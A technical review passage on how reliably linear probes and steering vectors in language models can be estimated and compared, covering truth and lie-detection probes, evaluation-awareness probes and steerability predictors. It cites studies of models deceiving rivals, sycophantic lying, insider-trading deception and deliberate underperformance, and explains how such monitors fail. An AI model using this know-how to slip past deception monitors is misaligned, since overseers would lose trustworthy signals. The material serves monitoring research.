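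Prompt wording also affects truth probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that instructing the model to assess correctness significantly changed the probes' geometry and could improve their transfer to other factual tasks.

Jayabahu separated the effect of refitting a probe from that of the prompt itself, using 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the truth on rival conversations. A single probe fitted on another wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14, so most of the spread came from refitting. But when the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two numbers, a direction frozen from the original task scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores helps a developer tell whether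 a change came from refitting or from the prompt.

The choice of prompts can change a steering vector's direction without much effect on its average performance. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun compared seven prompt types on 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. The types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86.

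Part of this difference may come from where Braun read the hidden state. Braun read it at the answer token for prompts that included the answer, and just before the model answered for the others. But even vectors from the three prompt types without an answer agreed with each other at only 0.32 to 0.44. Within two of these types, both with an instruction, vectors from just ten pairs agreed with the full-data vector at more than 0.95 for most datasets. If the pairs shared an instruction, it would affect every pair in the same way and raise this score, as in the four-template example.

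Vectors from all seven prompt types shifted the model toward the intended behaviour on average, and no type was consistently best. Datasets that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard with the others (a later section covers Braun's predictors of this difficulty). The effects on individual questions matched less well and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types, so the vectors aren't interchangeable despite their similar averages. Braun tested every vector on prompts in one format, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format.

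### When the labels are unstable

Resampling normally keeps each text's label fixed, which hides errors in the labels. This matters especially when the labels come from a single run of a model whose output varies.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies SEAL, a method for steering how a model reasons. SEAL uses keywords such as "wait" and "verify" to find paragraphs where the model reflects or changes its approach. It then subtracts the average hidden state of the other paragraphs from the average for these. The keywords marked 541 points in a small DeepSeek model's written reasoning on 100 mathematics problems.

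Zhuang and colleagues reran the model ten times from the text just before each point. At 292 points (54%), the behaviour never reappeared. It reappeared in at least eight runs at only 36 points, so they classed the other 93.3% of points as unstable. On average, the behaviour recurred in 16.7% of runs.

Keeping only the 36 stable points raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 42.6% to 49.6% when the model could write at most 1,024 tokens. Vectors from random sets of 36 points averaged 42.5%, so the gain did not come from using fewer points. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, but this version also removed directions associated with each question's subject. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Zhuang and colleagues chose the eight-in-ten threshold on the same 500 problems.

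In their simplified model, a point contributes the behaviour's direction only if the model is committed to the behaviour there, so the average signal is proportional to the recurrence rate. Filtering raises this rate from 0.167 to about 0.9, a factor of 5.4, but reduces the number of points by a factor of 15. The noise ratio r from the earlier section depends on the number of points times the squared signal, so it falls only by about half, if the noise per point stays the same and the average of the other paragraphs adds little error. A stricter threshold of 0.9 lowered accuracy because too few points remained.

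Bootstrapping the 541 points would not have identified the unstable ones, because each resample would contain roughly the same mix of stable and unstable points. A developer who labels texts from a model's output should rerun the generation for a sample of them and check whether the labeled behavior recurs before computing a direction. This is only a partial check, because a keyword can recur reliably without the model reconsidering its answer.

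### Confounds that survive every resample

Resampling also leaves confounds in place. In *Molecules Meet Language*, for example, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a model on molecules written as strings of symbols, then fitted linear probes for chemical properties to its internal vectors. The number of atoms other than hydrogen had a rank correlation of 0.976 with string length, so a probe for this property could largely rely on length.

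Elabid and colleagues refitted each probe on 100 bootstrap resamples, and the median cosine with the original direction was close to 1 for nearly all properties. This is expected, since sampling noise should be small with more than 600,000 training molecules and 256 dimensions. But they caution that a stable direction may still reflect a confound.

To test for this, they predicted each property from four features of the string, including its length, and trained new probes on the part these features could not predict. The share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.975 to 0.655 for the atom count, but only from 0.895 to 0.831 for a measure of carbon saturation. The bootstrap cosines stayed close to 1 after the adjustment, so they did not reflect how much the string features mattered.

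Shuffling the labels doesn't detect a confound either, because it breaks the label's link with the confound as well as with the concept. The adjustment used by Elabid and colleagues corrects only for the features they measured, and it can also remove real signal, since larger molecules have longer strings.

Truth probes have a similar problem with negation. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only in later layers, possibly because truth in affirmative statements coincides with whether the city and country belong together. Adding negated statements can separate these two properties, which coincide in every resample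 of the affirmative statements.

In the ally conversations of Jayabahu's game, described in the first section, truth and the prescribed answer always coincide, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Every resample preserves this match, so resampling cannot show whether the probe tracks truth or the prescribed answer.

A probe can still track the truth when the truth and the prescribed answer match in every training conversation (perfect aliasing). Two of the reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival conversations. The probe in the first section that scored 0.006 was trained on labels with the same ambiguity. We can tell these cases apart only by using conversations in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

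Training on both kinds of conversation, as in the first section, removes the aliasing. In four of the reward-trained models, the direction this produced had a cosine of only 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally-trained direction at the final layer. The game also assigned new letters to the two answers in every conversation, so the probe could not succeed by tracking the letter the model should write alone. But training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

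### Building data that break the coincidence

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova therefore added casually worded evaluation prompts and had a language model rewrite chat requests in benchmark format. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

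| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation prompts | Chat messages | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format even though the two training groups had matching lengths, which shows that controlling one confound can leave another in place.

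For a mean difference, the effect of crossing the two features is easy to calculate. Suppose that benchmark format shifts the hidden state by a vector c, whatever the prompt's purpose. If a share q₁ of the evaluation prompts and a share q₀ of the deployment prompts have this format, it contributes

(q₁ − q₀)c

to the mean difference. In the usual training data, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0, so the direction includes all of c. With equal shares, the contribution is zero. A trained probe may still give some weight to format in order to cancel noise, as the Fisher discriminant does.

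The second probe may have learned the prompts' source instead of their purpose. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset. Devbunova divided the pooled prompts at random into training and test sets, so the same sources appeared in both. Replacing the dialogue dataset with casual evaluation prompts from elsewhere would test whether the result depends on the source.

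A developer can guard against such coincidences when building a dataset:

1. List features that might vary with the concept, such as format, length, source, negation and the answer the instructions call for.
2. For the most plausible ones, collect texts with and without the feature in equal proportions for both classes.
3. Randomise incidental details, such as answer letters, separately for each text.
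4. Draw each class from several sources, and leave out one source at a time when refitting.
5. Report the score for each combination separately, because an average can hide a group that the probe gets almost entirely wrong.

Covering every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. Randomising the features that are less likely to be confounds keeps the dataset manageable, although in a small sample some will still correlate with the concept by chance.

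## Deciding whether two directions are the same

After refitting a direction on new prompts or sources, a developer must decide whether the old and new vectors count as the same direction. The earlier sections compared vectors by their cosine similarity, which suits the study of sampling error but doesn't directly test whether one vector could replace the other. Two monitors are interchangeable if they rank texts in the same order, and two steering vectors are interchangeable if adding either one changes the model's behaviour in the same way. A pair can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

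### Comparing two monitors

Suppose that two monitors score a hidden state h as u·h and v·h. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of the two scores is uᵀΣv, and their variances are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv. The correlation between the scores is therefore

uᵀΣv/√(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This quantity is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity of u and v. It has the same form as the ordinary cosine, but uses Σ to weight each axis in proportion to how much the data vary along it.

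For example, suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two monitors use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine between the directions is 0. The covariance of the scores is 100 − 0.01 = 99.99, and each score has a variance of 100.01, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.9998. The variation in both scores comes almost entirely from the first entry, so the monitors rank texts almost identically.

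Two monitors with highly correlated scores may still flag different texts if they flag only extreme scores. If the scores are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 and each monitor flags its top 1% of texts, the two share only slightly more than half of their flags. At a correlation of 0.9998, they share about 98%.

### Steering with the same two vectors

Now suppose the developer steers by adding 3 × (1, 1) or 3 × (1, −1). Both vectors raise the first entry by 3, or 0.3 standard deviations. The second entry has a standard deviation of 0.1, so one vector raises it by 30 standard deviations and the other lowers it by 30.

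The effect of adding a vector to the hidden state depends on the later layers. Adding a small vector v changes the model's outputs by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output to each entry of the hidden state. The outputs are usually the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. The cosine between Ju and Jv therefore shows whether adding u and adding v change the outputs in the same direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) uses this cosine as part of a measure for comparing autoencoder features, and proves that two perpendicular vectors can have exactly the same first-order effect.

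The next table shows the cosine for the two vectors in the example, assuming that each entry affects a separate output.

| Sensitivity to first entry | Sensitivity to second entry | Cosine between the effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.98 |

The covariance of the hidden states doesn't determine which row applies, because a model can respond strongly to an entry that hardly varies.

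The ordinary cosine also depends on the units of each entry. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that an invertible linear change of coordinates can change the cosine while preserving all the information in the vectors. Suppose the developer multiplies the second entry of every hidden state by 100, so that both entries have a variance of 100. The two probes must become (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) to give the same scores as before, with a cosine of 0.9998. The two steering vectors must become (1, 100) and (1, −100) to give the same push as before, with a cosine of −0.9998. The Mahalanobis cosine of the probes and the cosine between the steering effects stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates if the developer also converts Σ and J.

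Probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even when they start as the same list of numbers. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weights to a hidden state "a basic type mismatch". They argue that two hidden states should count as close if they lead to similar output probabilities. Their theory covers only vectors that the model converts directly into probabilities, which in a language model are the ones after the last layer.

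### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to study whether language models have a single truth direction (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026). They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated key tests on four smaller Llama and Qwen chat models and on the base versions of the chat models.

They assembled true and false examples of five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (the boiling point of water), logical (valid inferences), fictional (facts within a story) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). They also built two datasets in which lying takes a less usual form:

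- **Sycophantic lying:** The model first answers a science or mathematics question with no other context. It then sees the question again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lying:** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so it counts as a lie.

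The remaining three datasets were published tests of deception, involving insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. Ying and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another and to some of the published tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes trained on those lies also failed to transfer to the five kinds of truth, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 there, well below chance.

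The labels partly explain this. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked obedience would score 1. A score near 0.5 could mean that the probes track a mixture of the two, much like the published lie detectors in the first section that failed when obedience required a false answer.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though training on one dataset may not find it. But one dataset reverses the usual labels, so this direction can't simply represent literal truth. It also isn't unique. They removed the first general direction from the hidden states, trained another probe, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions, all with high accuracy across the datasets. After removing these and other partly shared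 directions, they found directions that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on most others. They describe the result as a spectrum from general to specific truth directions.

The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, so it couldn't separate good transfer from bad. For instance, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements, whereas the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional ones. The ordinary cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an R² (the share of variance a straight line accounts for) of 0.56, compared with 0.98 for the Mahalanobis cosine with Σ computed from the test data. The hidden states had 8,192 entries but an effective dimension below 100, so differences between probes along most axes hardly affected their scores.

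Training a base model into a chat model seems to make its representation of sycophantic lying less similar to its representations of other kinds of lying. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. In the Qwen models, this separation appeared only with a stronger ridge penalty, so the comparison depends partly on the estimator.

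Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with some of these directions on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions raised the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The direction that transferred best as a monitor was therefore the worse choice for steering here. However, these effects are small, changing the odds of the correct answer by about 5% and 7%. Factual questions also favour directions trained on facts over one that mixes facts with sycophancy.

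### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

The algebra partly explains the R² of 0.98. Let u be a probe from another dataset and v the Fisher discriminant for the target data. Multiplying v by the data covariance Σ gives a multiple of the mean difference Δμ (see the section on estimators), so the numerator uᵀΣv is proportional to u·Δμ, the gap between the two classes' average u scores on the target data. Dividing this gap by the spread of u's scores gives a measure of how well u separates the target classes, which AUROC also measures.

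Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, work out the relationship for two equally common classes with Gaussian scores. Let s be the gap between the class averages along u, divided by the within-class standard deviation. The AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the Fisher discriminant itself separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine between u and the discriminant is close to

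s/√(4 + s²)

Both quantities level off as s grows, so their graph against each other is nearly straight:

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × Mahalanobis cosine

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

They tested this on three models and 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. R² was above 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a mean difference instead of a trained probe, and to 0.83 when Σ was the within-class covariance. Ignoring the correlations between entries reduced R² on the general language tasks from 0.94 to almost zero. A developer therefore needs the full covariance matrix, or a regularised estimate of it, and not just the variance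 of each entry.

Predicting transfer this way requires a reference probe trained on labelled target data, and a developer with those labels could compute the AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for comparing two existing monitors, because estimating Σ requires only unlabelled texts.

The correlation between two monitors' scores depends on the texts used to measure it. Suppose two monitors each separate the classes by four within-class standard deviations but make unrelated errors. On a balanced sample, their scores have a correlation of 0.80 because both respond to the concept. On texts without the concept, the correlation is zero, so their false alarms overlap only by chance. If the concept is rare in practice, a balanced benchmark would make the two monitors look much more alike than they are.

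### Different vectors with similar steering effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. Suppose that a vector n has no first-order effect on the outputs, so Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Adding any multiple of n to v gives a vector with the same first-order effect, so there are infinitely many such vectors. Testing more prompts doesn't help distinguish them if n has no effect on any of those prompts.

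The argument applies only to the linear approximation and requires that such an n exist. An exact null direction is not guaranteed, because J has one row per vocabulary token, far more than the number of entries in a hidden state. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the covariance of hidden states from 200 prompts, not J, and found appreciable variance along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen 2.5 3B. But low variance along a direction does not imply that it has little effect on the outputs, as the two-entry example shows. Also, 200 hidden states can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 3,897 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inactive regardless of how the model used them.

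Venkatesh and Kurapath's behavioural tests are more direct. For five traits, such as formality and sentiment, they compared steering with v against steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector. They used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs, then computed Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. A larger test with 50 random vectors gave averages between 0.08 and 0.29, with sentiment above the threshold in both models. On some prompt sets, d reached about 0.7. They attribute the high values to the classifiers' higher variance on the traits where they occurred, but d is already divided by the standard deviation, so extra variance alone shouldn't raise it.

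The outputs were also less alike than the trait scores suggest. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the next-token logits 85% to 105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Replacing v with a random vector changed the logits even more, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but this is expected because the replacement also removes v's own effect. If v and the added vector had equally large, perpendicular effects on the logits, adding the vector would change them 0.71 times as much as the replacement would. The measured ratio in Qwen was 0.67 to 0.73, about what an ordinary random vector would produce.

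A better explanation, which Venkatesh and Kurapath also give, is that a random vector changes many logits without moving any one trait consistently. When the added vector is as long as v, the sum has a cosine of only 0.71 with v but still contains all of v. The experiment thus suggests that steering tolerates a fair amount of random error, which is encouraging for a developer with a noisy estimate. However, real sampling error is largest along the axes where the texts vary most, and the model may respond strongly to some of those axes.

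Their comparison of extraction methods is harder to interpret. Across ten combinations of model and trait, the mean difference and the first principal component had cosines of −0.54 to 0.32, while d was at most about 0.25 in size. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, the principal component there is −0.54 times the mean difference plus a perpendicular part of length 0.84. If effects add linearly, the perpendicular part would have to raise sentiment about 1.8 times as strongly per unit length as the mean difference does, to cancel the reversed part and match the mean difference's effect. That is possible, but it seems more likely that neither vector had much effect, a possibility raised in the first section.

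These experiments undercut the inference from "this vector makes the model more honest" to "this vector is the model's representation of honesty", since a different vector could have passed the same test. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". A developer who only wants to steer doesn't need the vector to be unique, only to have the intended effect. The experiments also don't show that most of the hidden-state space has no effect.

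### Allowing for noise

Sampling error lowers the cosine between two estimated directions even if the true directions are identical. For mean differences from separate samples, the expected cosine is approximately

true cosine × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the independent-sample agreements of the two directions. In the multilingual study by Said and colleagues, the sentiment directions in Gemma 4 E2B had agreements of about 0.92 in English and 0.18 in Yoruba. The two directions would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.41 even if both languages shared exactly the same true direction. A low observed value would be weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

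When the estimates are precise, two directions can be measurably different despite a high cosine. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), the directions for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B had a cosine of 0.943 (an angle of about 19 degrees). To estimate the noise, the study split each concept's stories into two halves, each with 500 stories per pole (such as warm and cold), and computed a vector from each half. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Warmth and empathy are therefore close but distinguishable, and a fixed cosine cutoff such as 0.9 would have wrongly treated them as the same direction.

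### Which score to report

For monitoring, a developer should report the Mahalanobis cosine, with the covariance matrix Σ estimated from unlabelled texts like those the monitor will score. If the monitor will flag only a small fraction of texts, the developer should also report the overlap between the sets of texts that the two directions flag.

For steering, the main score should be the cosine between the logit changes that the two vectors cause, measured on typical prompts at the strength the developer plans to use. Running the model with and without each vector gives these changes without computing J or assuming that the push is small. Joining the changes from all prompts into one list, as Suvorikova and colleagues do in their causal similarity, keeps opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling out.

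A similar comparison works for vectors at different layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) added steering vectors at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the average shifts they caused in the final layer's hidden state. The shifts from all layers except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75, while the shift from the last layer had a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest.

The size of each change also belongs in the report, because a cosine does not measure size. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between steering vectors from different datasets in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering with them had no effect on the target behaviour. Two vectors can also change the logits differently while having the same effect on the intended trait, so a low score needs to be checked with the behavioural tests in a later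 section.

| Question | Score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Would the two monitors rank texts alike? | Mahalanobis cosine | Unlabelled texts from the intended use |
| Would the two steering vectors change outputs alike? | Cosine between changes in the logits, with their sizes | Prompts from the intended use, run with each vector |
| How much does sampling error move the vector? | Ordinary cosine | Separate halves of the labelled data |

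All of these scores need the split-half and shuffled-label comparisons described earlier. The shuffled-label comparison is especially important for the Mahalanobis cosine, because chance can produce larger values than it does for the ordinary cosine. When the effective dimension is below 100, as in the truthfulness study, the Mahalanobis cosine between random directions has a standard deviation above 0.1, compared with about 0.01 for the ordinary cosine in 8,192 dimensions.

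## Predicting steering failure from the training activations

Comparing how two vectors change a model's outputs requires running the model with each one, usually at several layers and strengths. The hidden states used to compute the vectors are available beforehand, and several groups have tested whether they predict which vectors will steer well. The best simple predictors measure how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread. A direction's reproducibility depends on this separation too, but also on the number of texts. With enough texts, a direction can therefore be highly reproducible even when the classes are poorly separated, and still steer poorly.

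### Steerability and wrong-way inputs

Most of this research uses multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the target behaviour and the other does not. The model's propensity for the behaviour is the logit of the matching answer, y⁺, minus the logit of the other one, y⁻:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

The experimenter adds λv to the hidden state, where v is usually the mean difference at its original length, and records the average m at several values of λ. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line through these averages. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

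The average effect of steering can be positive even when many inputs respond in the opposite direction. Suppose that a push raises the logit of the intended answer by 1, but also raises answer A relative to answer B by 2 on every question. Then m rises by 3 when A is the intended answer and falls by 1 when B is. If each is the intended answer half the time, the average effect is +1, but the wrong-way fraction, which is the share of inputs for which steering lowers m, is one half.

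Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced the slope measure and examined effects on individual inputs. They tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5. Effects varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

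Part of this variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was A, others when it was B, and many worked better for "Yes" than for "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training pairs, so balancing alone does not prevent this bias.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, which raised the question of which property of the dataset matters.

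### Agreement and separation among the training pairs

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for predictors of steering failure in the hidden states. For each of 36 behaviours, they built a vector from 250 training pairs, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with λ = 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

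They computed two scores from the training pairs. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference dᵢ within each pair. The discriminability index d′ is calculated by projecting the hidden states onto the steering vector, then dividing the gap between the class averages by the within-class standard deviation, the same ratio used to predict AUROC in the previous section. Higher values of both scores went with larger average effects and fewer wrong-way inputs, and the correlations were statistically significant.

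*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's later thesis, also compares the average length of the pair differences with the length of the steering vector. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. Pair differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, leaving a short steering vector. If the differences are all equally long, directional agreement is one divided by this ratio, so it would be about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

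This suggests that the correlation with average effect is partly due to vector length. Pair differences had similar lengths across datasets, so the vectors for the least steerable behaviours were at most about half as long as those for the most steerable, and gave the model a weaker push at λ = 1. Length is less likely to explain the wrong-way inputs, because rescaling a small push changes the size of its effect but not the sign.

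The thesis attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that no single direction represents well. Tan and colleagues had also suggested that a dataset might mix several behaviours that the model represents separately. Low directional agreement fits both explanations, but only the second gives a reason to divide the dataset.

Separation scores from trained classifiers need more caution. The thesis also projected the hidden states onto a Fisher discriminant and a logistic probe, and found little or no overlap between the classes, even for hard-to-steer behaviours. This is unsurprising with 1,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions, as the first section explained.

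Even d′ along the mean difference is too high when it is computed on the same texts as the direction. With n independent texts per class and no signal, d′ is about √(2d_eff/n), where d_eff is the effective dimension from the section on split halves. If d_eff is 100, d′ is about 0.9 with 250 texts per class and 2.0 with 50. Computing the direction on one half of the texts and d′ on the other avoids this inflation.

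### Stable vectors that steer poorly

The thesis also tested how quickly the vectors converged with more pairs. It computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of up to 150 of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The vectors converged faster for more steerable datasets.

Because the reference contains every subset, these scores overstate the agreement between separate samples. Let t be the variance of a single pair difference divided by the squared length of the true mean difference (T/|s|² in the earlier notation). The expected cosine between a vector from m pairs and one from all N pairs is

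√((1 + t/N)/(1 + t/m))

With m = 150 and N = 500, a score of 0.95 gives a t of about 24. The agreement between two independent samples of 150 pairs would then be 1/(1 + 24/150), or about 0.86. With 250 pairs, the number used in the steering experiments, it would be about 0.91.

The length ratios lead to a similar estimate. If pair differences are about equally long, t is one less than the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 2 gives 3 and a ratio of 4 gives 15. With 250 pairs, independent samples would agree at 0.99 for a ratio of 2, 0.94 for a ratio of 4, and still 0.91 for a ratio of 5.

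The vectors for hard-to-steer behaviours were therefore probably quite reproducible, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why steering had the opposite of the intended effect on up to half of the inputs. A developer who checked only split-half agreement would have had little warning of this failure.

### Signal-to-noise ratio across six models

Braun and colleagues tested one model at one layer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families at many layers. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, seven on safety, and one for each of the five kinds of truth from the truthfulness study in the previous section. They built mean-difference vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

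They compared steerability with four scores, including SNR, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the summed variances of the two classes. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, SNR correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, so a straight line would account for about 58% of the variance. Within individual models, r ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement correlated almost as strongly (0.63 to 0.82), but an estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy correlated much more weakly (0.16 to 0.39).

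This correlation could arise just because middle layers have both high SNR and high steerability, or because some datasets have both at every layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore removed each layer's average effect to compare datasets, and separately removed each dataset's average effect to compare layers. The correlation was 0.74 in both cases. The rank correlation was 0.72 between datasets but only 0.56 between layers, so SNR may be less dependable for ranking the layers of one dataset.

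Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the number of independent observations is closer to 38 than to the number of dataset-layer combinations. With 38 observations, an r of 0.76 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.87.

Vector length is a concern here too, because Bhattarai and Alhanai steered with unscaled vectors, so a longer mean difference raises both the SNR and the push per unit of λ. On the personality datasets, the full SNR was generally a better predictor than its numerator or denominator alone in every model except Qwen 3 4B, so length doesn't seem to explain the whole correlation. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length, or with equal side effects as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, would be a cleaner test.

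To find out why SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states with a known concept direction by adding the concept feature to 20 to 120 randomly chosen noise features. Only the concept feature's average differed between the two classes. In each of 6,000 runs, they computed a mean difference from 400 pairs. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of active noise features and about zero with the overlap between features. They suggest that SNR predicts steerability because it tracks how well the mean difference recovers the true direction.

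The 0.91 mostly confirms the sampling theory from the earlier section, where this cosine is 1/√(1 + r) and r is 1/(n × SNR), so the cosine has to rise with SNR when n is fixed. The simulation used very weak signals. Even the widest gap and the fewest noise features imply a true SNR below 0.01, so sampling error was large despite the 400 pairs. Sampling error was probably much smaller in the Llama 2 experiments. The simulation also has no confounds and no model to steer, so it can't show whether better recovery leads to better steering.

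### What more data can change

The same theory connects the research on steerability with the research on reproducibility. Substituting r = 1/(n × SNR) into the formula for independent-sample agreement, 1/(1 + r), gives

agreement = n × SNR/(1 + n × SNR)

| True SNR | 50 texts per class | 500 texts per class | 5,000 texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
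| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Three cells contain 0.91, but their SNRs differ by a factor of 100. If SNR predicts steerability, these three equally reproducible directions would differ greatly in how well they steer. Collecting more texts moves a developer to the right in the table but does not change the SNR.

More data still helps by reducing side effects and the variation between samples. An estimated vector is the true mean difference plus an error. If the model's response is roughly linear, the error adds nothing to the slope on average, so vectors from 50 and 500 texts per class have about the same expected steerability. But the error also disturbs the model in directions unrelated to the concept. At an SNR of 0.02, the error is as long as the signal with 50 texts per class, and its squared length falls to a tenth of the signal's with 500.

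The SNR that a developer computes from the data is also too high. The squared length of the estimated mean difference includes the squared length of its error, so on average

measured SNR ≈ true SNR + 1/n

With 50 texts per class, pure noise gives a measured SNR of about 0.02. Subtracting 1/n from the measured SNR corrects for this, which matters when comparing datasets of different sizes. The one-pass formula for agreement in the section on split halves already includes this correction. The correction doesn't change the ranking of layers within one dataset, because n is the same for every layer.

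These formulas tend to understate the agreement for paired prompts, because differences between questions add to the variance of both classes but cancel within each pair. The developer should use the variance of the pair differences instead.

### Concepts that are present but do not steer

Separation describes the hidden states, but steering also depends on what the later layers do with them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) takes the output into account by using a predictor based on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. The score is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token.

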